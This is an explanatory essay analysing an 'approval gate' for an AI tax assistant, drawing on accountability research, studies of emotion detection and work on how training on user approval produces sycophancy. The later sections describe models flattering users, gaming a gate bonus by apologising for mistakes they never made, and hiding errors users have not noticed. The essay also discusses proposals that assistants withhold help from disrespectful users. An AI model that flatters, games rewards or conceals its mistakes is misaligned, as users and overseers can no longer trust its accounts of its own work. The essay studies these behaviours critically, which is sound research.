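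*An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) summarises the review as finding that people typically think in more complex ways and judge better when they know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. People who learn only afterwards that they have to answer for a decision tend to justify what they did.

An earlier experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, shows the pattern more clearly. They asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some of these people that their partner was liberal, others that the partner was conservative, and the rest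 nothing about the partner's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half did so afterwards.

The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who considered only one side of an issue got a low score, and someone who saw several sides and connected them got a higher one.

| Whom people expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts written before committing | Complexity of thoughts written after committing | Position when thoughts came first (7 is most liberal) |
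|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who knew their audience's views adjusted their own towards them, while people who had to guess considered more sides of the question. Once people had committed themselves to a position, having to answer to somebody made their thinking simpler, and they mostly looked for reasons they were right.

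These effects are modest. The largest gain in complexity was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and complex thinking is not necessarily accurate. The participants gave opinions on capital punishment, which can't be marked right or wrong the way an answer about a tax deadline can.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to adopt the audience's view to save effort, but only those who had time to write down their thoughts first shifted toward it. The researchers suggest that these people were trying to see the issue from their partner's point of view. If so, conformity does not always come from laziness, and extra time to think may not prevent it.

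Something similar happens among professionals. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. It reports that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Researchers differ over how encouraging the literature is as a whole. Tetlock told The Atlantic that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical, and that most forms do not improve judgement. But *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019), which covers 266 experiments, reports many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. In both accounts the details of the arrangement matter, and they count against a simple approval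 gate. The designer has already told the assistant what it got wrong and how she feels about it, so it has a good idea of her views, and she starts holding it to account only after it has given its answer.

The gate also rewards the wrong thing, because it opens when the user is satisfied. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) compare holding analysts accountable for their methods with holding them accountable for whether they turn out to be right. Checks on methods can become empty rituals, and people can manipulate measures of results. At Heinz, for example, managers whose bonuses depended on rising earnings changed the timing of shipments to produce them. Making policymakers' satisfaction the goal carries another risk, which Tetlock and Mellers call "sycophantic attitude shifting". An approval gate is closest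 to this last arrangement.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a language model. Hall and colleagues describe accountability as a state of mind that works through people's concern for their image and status and their expectation of rewards or punishments. A model may not have any such concern. People who have committed themselves to a position tend to defend it, but in the test by Sharma and colleagues described earlier, Claude 1.3 nearly always backed down when someone objected. The finding about timing in people therefore doesn't carry over directly to models.

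The finding about known audiences is more likely to carry over to models, because it could hold even without embarrassment or ambition. If training has rewarded a model for pleasing people, information about what would please a particular user makes pleasing her easier. Models also learn from human writing and might imitate how people behave in front of an audience. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by running the 1989 experiment on a model.

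Hall and colleagues discuss a theory that people with good political skills can make others trust them more and so face less scrutiny. An assistant that repairs a relationship charmingly could have the same effect without intending to, and the designer might stop checking its dates.

### Should users have to answer to the assistant?

In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make the opposite proposal, that an assistant should engage positively with a user only if the user respects the relevant norms of human relationships. They worry that an assistant that accepts anything may let people harm themselves, help them harm others, or teach them to expect the same tolerance from friends and colleagues. They treat what developers owe as a separate question, so they are not proposing to hold users accountable instead of the company.

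The assistant would have three ways to respond. It could distance itself by becoming more neutral and less talkative, for example with someone who uses offensive language. It could disengage by refusing a request, such as to help someone cheat in an exam. It could also discourage the user by offering corrective feedback or prompting reflection. Lange and colleagues want the response to be proportionate and to start gently in most cases. They do not specify the norms, which they think depend on culture and context, and they acknowledge that the thresholds need much more empirical work.

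The two proposals differ in how the assistant should react to rudeness. If the designer writes, "Fine, the new date's right, you useless machine," an approval gate opens because she has accepted the correction. Under the rival proposal, the insult could be a reason for the assistant to become cooler. If she instead says politely that she still isn't satisfied, the gate stays shut, but an assistant that responds to norms has no reason to withdraw any warmth.

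The proposal is most convincing where other people are at risk. One of its examples is a user who wants advice on carrying out an acid attack. That user's approval should not make the assistant more forthcoming, because the user has no right to waive the victim's interests. Murphy's point about forgiveness applies here too. The designer may excuse a mistake that affects only her own taxes, but she has no authority to decide for someone she wants to injure.

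It is much less convincing as a rule for everyday anger. When the designer shouts about a wrong deadline, she is also holding the assistant to account, however crudely. Lange and colleagues suggest offering only "a basic level of assistance" to some disrespectful or uncooperative users. If the assistant did that here, it would be penalising her for complaining about its mistake, and she would get less help with her taxes just when she had learned that she needed more. Lange and colleagues also say that assistants should be sensitive to context and that frustration sometimes calls for patience, so a careful version of the rule might avoid this. But the assistant would have to tell justified anger from abuse, and she would have no obvious way to appeal its decision.

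Lange and colleagues also suggest that an assistant become more distant when someone shows signs of unhealthy attachment to it. That could protect some people, but an assistant could also turn cold on a lonely user because software has mistaken her confiding in it for unhealthy attachment. A user's control over the relational state is valuable partly because it guards against such mistakes. It would be safer for the assistant to refuse requests that would harm other people, whatever the user wants, and to leave her more say over how warmly it talks to her.

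### What can the company change from outside?

Both proposals treat the relationship as one between a user and an assistant. Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that this leaves out the company, which can change how the assistant behaves at any time. In February 2023, for example, an update to the companion app Replika removed sexually explicit roleplay. Users described companions they had known for months as cold, or as a different person, and could not reverse the update by talking to them.

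Lange sets out three conditions that the norms of personal relationships usually presuppose:

- What each party contributes comes from that party, not from an outsider's specifications.
- No outsider can decide at will how either party responds.
- No outsider can replace either party while the relationship officially continues.

Friendships usually meet all three conditions, and Lange argues that even a chat with a barista can. A manager sets the barista's hours and menu but does not control their personality. AI companions meet none of the conditions, because the company specifies the character, can rewrite it overnight, and can put a new model behind the same name and conversation history.

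One objection is that other relationships have third parties too, such as the parents who employ a nanny. Lange replies that parents can set a nanny's duties and ask for gentler bedtimes, but if they dislike the nanny's temperament, they have to hire someone else. An AI company can change an assistant's temperament without replacing the assistant.

Lange uses "unilateral relationship revision power" to mean a company's ability to change how an AI interacts when nobody inside the interaction can answer for the change. Telling users about this power does not remove it. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano secretly supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she could not hold Christian answerable for words that were not his, and speaking to Christian would not reach Cyrano.

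This makes the designer's control over the gate seem rather limited. She decides when the assistant moves from "repair" to "open", but the company decides what the assistant does in each state, how the detector interprets her messages, whether the state expires and what happens to the record of her anger. Suppose she withholds approval for a week because the assistant still hasn't explained the wrong date. The company then releases an update that clears every unresolved repair, and the next morning the assistant greets her warmly even though she still hasn't approved. If she complains, the assistant may apologise, but the company made the change. Lange makes the same point about settings in general, noting that users can adjust a companion's name, character and responses only within limits that the company can change.

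She can still hold the company to account in other ways. She can ask for a refund, complain to a regulator or move to a competitor. Companies do reverse changes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Lange accepts that these remedies exist but says they address the user as a customer, not as a participant in a relationship. Even reversing the update would be another product decision made from outside the relationship.

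For the user of a tax assistant, being treated as a customer might be enough. The designer wants the right date and perhaps some money towards a late fee, and she does not need to reconcile with software. Someone whose companion changed overnight may have lost something that a refund cannot replace. This difference is compatible with Lange's argument, in which the power to revise an assistant is wrong only when the product also encourages people to expect the commitment, safety and answerability of a personal relationship. Other considerations can outweigh this wrong, and it does not arise with a calculator, which encourages no such expectations.

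An approval gate could be counterproductive for an ordinary assistant because it would encourage expectations that, in Lange's view, nobody inside the conversation can meet. When the assistant corrects the date and shows the source, it treats the designer as a customer. But if it remains contrite until she accepts the apology, it invites her to treat the mistake as a breach between two parties, which she can forgive or refuse to forgive.

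Her control would be worth more if the company also accepted limits on its own power. Lange proposes independent review of updates that affect established relationships, advance notice of personality changes, an opt-out period, and restrictions on making money from intimate disclosures. These duties resemble Bovens's model of accountability, as Lange points out, but with the company as the actor. They would only partly make up for the missing answerability.

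Lange says the designer could avoid the problem entirely by running the assistant on her own computer and controlling everything that shaped its behaviour, because no outside company could then revise it. She would also have no company running the service to complain to when the assistant got the date wrong.

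## How reliably can an AI tell that a user approves?

An approval gate should open when the user has accepted the repair, but an emotion-recognition system can infer this only from her message, voice or face. It can confuse four things: what she feels, what she expresses, what an observer would say she feels, and whether she accepts the repair.

Suppose the assistant has just told the designer that her tax return is due on 15 April, not 30 April. She might reply in any of these ways.

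| Her reply | What she feels | What an observer might say she feels | Does she accept the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine. Thanks." | Resigned | Satisfied | No, she has given up and will ring an accountant |
| "15 April! You could have cost me a fortune." | Angry | Angry | Yes |
| "Oh great, another date." | Annoyed | Pleased, if the observer misses the sarcasm | No |
| "ok, can I deduct my laptop?" | Nothing much | Nothing much | Yes |

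A gate that opened whenever she seemed happy would get all four examples wrong. The examples are deliberately awkward, but they are all ordinary. Most research on emotion detection trains and tests software on observers' labels, and far less asks people what they felt. None of the studies below measures whether a user accepted a repair, so the evidence mostly concerns an easier problem than deciding when to open the gate.

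### Reading text

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users. The users marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or chose "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post.

The researchers scored the labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed labels. People who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, other people 0.28, and the models 0.40. The models did better than both groups of people, but still badly. Some of their errors wouldn't matter to a gate, for example confusing joy with excitement. Missing relief would matter, since you might hope to see it in someone whose tax problem has just gone away, and relief was among the hardest emotions for both people and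 models to identify. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) reports a similar problem. When the words Reddit users had chosen for their own emotions were hidden, language models' answers matched those words poorly.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dissatisfaction with a ChatGPT reply can be detected from the user's next message. Users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and 17.8% of the 824 messages tested followed a marked reply. The score was roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a marked reply, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector, so random guessing would get 17.8%. GPT-5.1 got 25.9%, and a small model trained for the task got 33.1%.

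When GPT-5.1 could also see the reply the user was reacting to, its score fell to 19.9%. Saito and colleagues suspect it mistook changes of topic for dissatisfaction. In one case, a user who wasn't dissatisfied had pasted in a line of code that didn't follow from the reply. The designer's question about her laptop could cause the same mistake.

An AI can do better when it is predicting an observer's opinion of how the user feels. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied 555 real conversations with an automated booking and reception service. Three of the company's own experts judged which users were frustrated, without asking the users. GPT-4o identified 96% of the conversations they had labeled frustrated and correctly classified 83% of the others as not frustrated. The company's existing list of insults and angry words had caught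 only 1% of the frustrated ones. GPT-4o saw whole conversations, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the earlier test. Still, the difference is what you would expect if guessing an observer's opinion is easier than guessing what a user feels.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also found that when simpler sentiment tools read a whole conversation, the system's own apologies tended to mask the user's frustration. An assistant in repair apologises a lot, so it could distort the sentiment reading that determines when it may leave repair.

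Praise is also hard to use. In the chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied, positive feedback was rare, and users sometimes gave it because the model had complied with a request it should have refused. That approval is genuine, but it would be a bad reason to make an assistant more forthcoming.

### Politeness and sarcasm

"Thank you" is the most obvious sign of approval in text, but people often say it just to end a conversation. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that estimates whether users are satisfied and lists its reasons. In one example, an assistant tells a user that the dates they wanted are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines, says thank you, and leaves without a booking. The system predicts that the user was satisfied, which may be right, and gives the thanks as its top reason.

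Checking an AI's ratings of user satisfaction against human reviews may not reveal that it mistakes politeness for approval. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats thanks as a sign of satisfaction and reports that manual reviews matched a language model's ratings in over 87% of cases. The reviewers and the model could agree and still be wrong about the user if both mistook politeness for satisfaction.

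*T-FIX* (2025), which asked experts to check a model's explanations, found the model reliable on plain markers of politeness, such as "please" and "thank you", but less reliable on politeness that was indirect or depended on context or culture.

Recent models are much better at noticing when polite words are hostile. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) tested this with scenes from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rival consorts. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment is an accusation. GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 89.6% of lines as genuine politeness, mock politeness or open rudeness, but scored only 58.4 out of 100 when describing how each listener would react.

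With the drama, a model gets the scene and the cast, and the correct answers come from an expert's commentary on the script. The assistant has no such commentary on the designer. It may well spot the sarcasm in "Oh great, another date", but it can't tell from "Fine. Thanks." that she is about to call an accountant.

### Reading voices

A voice assistant can also use tone, which should help. Researchers at a 2025 contest tested software on podcast speech, which is more natural than the acted recordings common in this field. According to *MATER* (2025), the training set had 84,260 clips, and the test set had 3,200 spread evenly over seven emotions and neutral. The best system in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reached an average F1 of 44%, compared with 33% for the organisers' baseline and about 12.5% for random guessing.

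*Lessons Learnt* (2025) raised accuracy from 47.5% to 60.5% on a different test set from the same collection. All these scores may overstate the software's accuracy, because the organisers left out clips the annotators couldn't agree on.

Ordinary irritation seems harder for an AI to detect than strong emotion. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) played the same questions in neutral and frustrated voices to eight models that take in speech directly. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Human listeners judged excerpts from these recordings correctly 65.3% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Seven of the models recognised strong, acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so they could detect some emotion from tone.

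The voices were synthetic, so real ones might be easier or harder to read. If the result holds for real speech, the designer could say "Right, 15 April, thank you" in an irritated voice and the gate would still open.

Software that agrees with human listeners may still be wrong about what the speaker feels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on listeners' labels and compared the models' predictions with what speakers reported feeling, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In a set of 273 unscripted monologues, the models scored close to 0 on how calm or excited the speakers felt and about 0.3 on how positive or negative they felt, and the human listeners did no better.

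The models did much better when the subject mattered to the speaker. Agreement about positive and negative feelings rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 on the most personally significant material. A detector might work better when the designer describes a penalty that could ruin her business than when she acknowledges a routine correction.

### Reading faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence that faces reveal emotions. It cites an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expression people usually associate with an emotion, such as a scowl for anger, appeared on average in only 19% of emotional events. In one study of judo fighters, only 8 of 55 winners gave the smile that supposedly indicates real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with somebody at the time.

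Neither a smile nor its absence is strong evidence of whether someone is happy. Barrett and colleagues note that people can produce a convincing smile on purpose and often smile to show friendliness or submission. This is a particular problem for an approval gate, because a user may smile just to get an awkward exchange over with.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a summary in Psychological Science in the Public Interest, describes a companion article arguing that people express more than 20 emotions if you also consider voice, body and context. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. People's average expressions predicted the average feeling a video produced "with remarkable accuracy". But individuals varied widely, and an AI has to judge whether one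 user approves at one moment.

### Whom does the software misread?

Models can misread anger more often in some dialects than in others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared tweets in General American English with tweets in African American Vernacular English. Black annotators fluent in the dialect decided which of the African American Vernacular English tweets were angry. Among tweets that weren't angry, SpanEmo, a popular text model, wrongly found anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English. Profanity influenced the models and annotators from outside the community more than it influenced the fluent annotators.

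If those rates carried over to an assistant, and a false reading of anger kept the gate shut, the gate would miss 25 in every 100 acceptances from the first group and 60 in every 100 from the second. The assistant would go on apologising to the second group, and withholding suggestions from them, more often because of how they write.

Similar problems occur with faces and voices:

- *Race:* *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) records a 2018 test in which two commercial tools interpreted Black basketball players' faces as more negative than white players' faces. One of them rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much.
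- *Culture:* *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found that many facial expressions were subtler in Japan. According to *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, when members of indigenous communities described faces in their own words, they agreed with people elsewhere only on how pleasant and how intense the feeling was, not on which emotion it was.
- *Age:* *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a review in which only 5 of 92 speech datasets included people aged 65 or over.
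- *Disability:* *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) warns that voice analysis may classify autistic people's speech as "atypical" or "monotonous".

Telling the model who the user is may not help much. When Li and colleagues included the writer's age, gender and race in the prompt, it made very little practical difference. It might also introduce stereotypes. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B became less accurate at identifying emotions when researchers asked it to take the perspective of someone from an underrepresented group.

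### When there is no single correct label

Measuring accuracy requires a known right answer, but annotators often disagree about what it is. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people compared two conversations and guessed which system the user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option. The two people in a pair gave the same answer only 47.4% of the time.

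Annotators sometimes disagree because they are careless, but some messages support more than one reading. "Fine. Thanks." could come from someone relieved, bored or defeated. *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* summarises a proposal by Keito Inoshita to treat the spread of labels as the thing to measure. More annotators give a better estimate of that spread, but their labels will not necessarily converge on one answer.

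Small panels of annotators can miss disagreement about what a message expresses. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a message "relieved" and 30% would call it "resigned". Three annotators chosen at random would all say "relieved" 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all say "resigned" 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so this ambiguous message would get a unanimous label 37% of the time. A model trained on such data might output "relieved, 94%". That figure is the score the model gives the label relative to the others, not the probability that the designer feels relieved. Barrett and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often call agreement between judges "accuracy".

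It may also be a mistake to discard clips whose annotators disagreed. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, included clips without an agreed label in their training data and won their part of the 2025 contest.

Acceptance differs from emotion because the user can settle it herself. The designer may not know whether she is relieved or resigned, but she can decide whether the matter is closed. *Interpretive Authority* argues that people should have the final word even on what they feel, and that software should show how uncertain its readings are. Someone who disagrees about feelings can still accept that asking the designer whether the matter is closed is better than inferring it from her emotions.

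### How often would the gate open by mistake?

Even a fairly good detector would often open the gate wrongly, because most messages do not express acceptance. Assume that 20% of the designer's messages express real acceptance, that the detector catches 80% of these, and that it correctly rejects 85% of the rest. All three figures are made up for illustration. Out of 1,000 messages:

- 200 express acceptance. The detector catches 160 of them and misses 40.
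- 800 do not. The detector correctly rejects 680 and wrongly finds acceptance in 120.
- The gate opens 160 + 120 = 280 times. It is right 160 ÷ 280 = 57% of the time and wrong 120 ÷ 280 = 43% of the time.

Suppose she sends ten messages in a row without accepting anything. If the detector's errors are independent, it has about a 20% chance (0.85^10) of getting all ten right, and therefore about an 80% chance of at least one false opening.

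Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

| Assumption changed | Openings that are right | Chance of a false opening in ten messages without acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 80% |
| The detector catches every acceptance | 63% | 80% |
| It correctly rejects 95% of the rest | 80% | 40% |
| It correctly rejects 99% of the rest | 95% | 10% |
| Only 5% of messages express acceptance | 22% | 80% |

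The designer needs a detector that hardly ever reports acceptance when there is none. Detecting more of the real acceptances barely helps. Such a detector is hard to build when replies can be as ambiguous as "Fine. Thanks."

The assumed 85% is close to the 83% that GPT-4o achieved in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study, though that study tested for frustration and scored the model against observers' labels. The assumed 80% may be too high. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for feedback of any kind in real chats, it found only 36% of the messages that contained some. Newer models may do better, but Saito and colleagues' results with GPT-5.1 suggest that the user's own view is still hard to infer from a single message.

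The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the designer always writes politely, the detector may misread her every time but never misread someone blunter. In the extreme case, it would misread the same 15% of users in every message and nobody else. The chance of at least one false opening over ten messages would then be 15% rather than 80%, but those users would get all of them.

### Which mistake is worse?

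When the gate opens too early, the assistant leaves repair while something may still be wrong. The designer can complain again and return it to repair if she is angry, but she probably won't bother if she has given up. These mistakes are therefore most likely to go uncorrected for the users the assistant has let down most.

When the AI fails to detect a user's approval, she has to keep placating it even though she has already accepted its correction. She may learn that "PERFECT, thank you!!!" works where "ok" did not, which makes her thanks even weaker evidence of what she thinks.

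The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If *p* is the probability that the user has accepted, *F* is the harm from a false opening and *M* is the harm from a missed approval, then opening the gate has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and keeping it shut has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Opening is better when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the detector's 57% is good enough. If a false opening is three times as bad as a missed approval, the threshold is 75%, and 57% is too low.

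A single gate applies one threshold to everything in the repair state, which is a weakness of the design. Another apology does little good, so the assistant could drop the contrite tone on weak evidence that she approves. Rechecking her dates is almost no trouble for her and could save her a penalty, so her apparent mood is a poor reason to stop.

### Would a button do better?

Explicit approval removes most of the guesswork. If the designer presses "settled", the system doesn't have to infer a feeling from her words and then infer acceptance from the feeling. Her dialect, age and tone of voice also stop mattering, as long as she can use the button.

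But users may press the button without having accepted the correction, out of politeness, because they are tired of being asked, or to make the apologies stop. No study cited here measures how often this happens, but even a few such presses could matter, because people rarely use feedback buttons. Suppose users press "settled" after 3% of the messages in which they accept a correction and after 0.5% of the others. In the same 1,000 messages, 200 of which are acceptances, that makes 6 sincere presses and 4 insincere ones. The gate would be right only 60% of the times it opened, hardly better than the detector, and it would miss 194 of the 200 acceptances.

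Asking her directly would get more answers, but doing so after every message would be maddening. A reasonable compromise is to ask only when the detector finds approval, and to open the gate only if she confirms it. With the original assumptions, the assistant would ask 280 times in 1,000 messages. 120 of those questions would come too soon, which would be annoying but less harmful than opening the gate by mistake.

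It might be more useful to ask what is still wrong than whether the user approves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, a larger model fixed 89% of problems with feedback and 70% without it, while a smaller model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it. They then took cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which version was better. It chose the fixed version just 34% of the time for the larger model's answers and 54% for the smaller model's.

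The exact percentages are uncertain because another model judged which problems counted as fixed, and human checkers agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations. They agreed with it much more in a second test, which used answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. In that test, the judge model still chose the larger model's fixed version only 55% of the time, compared with 81% for the smaller model's.

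Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this bias in the judges explains why earlier work, including that of Liu and colleagues, found user feedback so hard to learn from. If they are right, an assistant often can't tell whether its repair has worked, which is a good reason to involve the user. The content of her complaint, such as "You still haven't told me where 30 April came from", helps by giving the assistant something to fix, but neither a smile nor a button conveys that content.

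## Does training on users' approval teach a model to seek it?

Training on users' approval can teach a model to seek it, but doesn't always. Training makes a model flatter people more when flattering replies get a higher reward than accurate ones, and less when they get a lower one. The effect of an approval gate therefore depends mainly on whether flattering replies open it more often than accurate ones do.

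The question arises only if the company uses the gate in training, not just as a switch. Developers have already trained models on similar signals, including thumbs-ups, heart emojis and the moods of simulated users.

### How a reward changes a model's replies

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If reply A has a reward of r_A and reply B has a reward of r_B, then

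P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that one reply beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88% of the time.

Developers then train the assistant to earn a high reward, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this training, in which the model can adopt any probabilities at all. The best it can do is

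new probability = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger training. (Their paper defines β the other way up, so there a larger β means stronger training.)

Suppose the designer asks whether she can deduct a holiday flight because she answered a client's emails on the trip. Before training, the model is equally likely to reply "Yes, smart thinking!" and to explain why she can't. The flattering reply scores 1 higher, which means raters chose it 73% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model also gives it 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and the model gives it 88% of the time. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the model gives it 98% of the time, even though raters chose it only 73% of the time.

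The effect also depends on how often the original model flatters. If it would have flattered her in only 0.1% of replies, the same training raises this to 0.7% or 5%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model hardly changes if it is already confident of the right answer regardless of what the user believes.

### Adding a bonus for opening the gate

Suppose the company also rewards the model each time the gate opens. The assistant has given the designer the wrong deadline and is in repair. It could send a soothing reply or a thorough one, both of which give the right date. The soothing reply adds a warm apology, while the thorough one admits that another date it gave her last week was also wrong. She accepts the soothing reply 80% of the time and the thorough one 40%, because more bad news annoys her.

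A bonus of *b* then adds an average of 0.8*b* to the soothing reply and 0.4*b* to the thorough one, so it shifts the difference by 0.4*b* in favour of soothing her. In the table, the two replies start equally likely. All the numbers are invented.

| Reward apart from the gate | Bonus | Overall lead of the soothing reply | Soothing reply chosen at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing reply scores 1 higher | 0 | 1.0 | 88% | 98% |
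| Soothing reply scores 1 higher | 1 | 1.4 | 94% | 99.6% |
| Thorough reply scores 0.5 higher | 0 | −0.5 | 27% | 12% |
| Thorough reply scores 0.5 higher | 2 | 0.3 | 65% | 77% |

The bonus makes little difference if the original reward already favours the soothing reply, but it matters much more if the original reward favours the thorough one. In that case, stronger training makes the soothing reply rarer when the bonus, *b*, is below 1.25 and more common when it is above that. At 1.25, 0.4*b* equals the thorough reply's lead of 0.5.

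The bonus does no harm if both replies earn it equally often, because it then adds the same amount to each. It would help if users were more willing to accept thorough replies. But the model is rewarded for what the detector registers, so if the detector classifies a resigned "Fine. Thanks." as acceptance, replies that make people give up will also earn the bonus.

If the assistant earns a bonus each time the gate opens, it could also collect that bonus repeatedly by apologising for mistakes it hadn't made, since each apology would shut the gate and the user's reassurance would reopen it. The company could prevent this by deducting the same amount whenever the gate shuts, but training would then penalise the assistant for admitting mistakes and favour keeping quiet about errors the user hadn't noticed.

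### What do people reward?

Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who looked at what human raters had preferred in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model to estimate how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

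The researchers then wrote or generated replies to people who held one of 266 misconceptions. Some replies corrected the misconception in a sentence, some corrected it and explained why, and some agreed with it persuasively. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement above the one-sentence correction 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

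This suggests that the designer's assistant will do badly if it says only "No, you can't deduct that" and much better if it also gives the reason. But these raters had advantages that she lacks, since they did not hold the misconception and had no money at stake.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to favour replies that confirm it. They have not tested this. If they are right, an approval gate is close to the worst case, since the person who wrote the message always judges the reply.

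They measured how often existing public reward models score agreement above accuracy. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, though the factual replies scored higher on most. Agreement came out ahead slightly more often after challenges such as "Are you sure?" than after tentative suggestions, which is a bad sign for an assistant trying to repair a strained exchange.

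Which way a reward model leans depends on how strongly raters prefer one reply to another, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose that 60% of raters choose the agreeable reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreeable reply is dangerous. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these shares to log-odds of about +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. The average across all ten is slightly below zero, so the reward would lean towards correcting people even though agreement usually won. The average can also mislead when training is strong, because e^(reward ÷ β) grows so quickly that a few flattering replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh all the rest.

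### When stronger training reduces sycophancy

Best-of-N sampling is a quick way to see what a reward encourages. A model writes N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the model, but a larger N selects more strongly for reward, much as a smaller β does. When Shapira and colleagues tried it, sycophancy increased with N on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

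Experiments on Claude 2's reward model gave mixed results. Sharma and colleagues measured three habits: giving kinder feedback on work the user liked, changing an answer to match the user's belief, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling made the feedback more biased but reduced the other two habits. During reinforcement learning, both the biased feedback and the repeated mistakes increased. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so training on approval can't be the only cause.

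A reward can reduce sycophancy and still leave a lot of it. In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best one. The reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have picked one only about 25% of the time, when no truthful reply was available.

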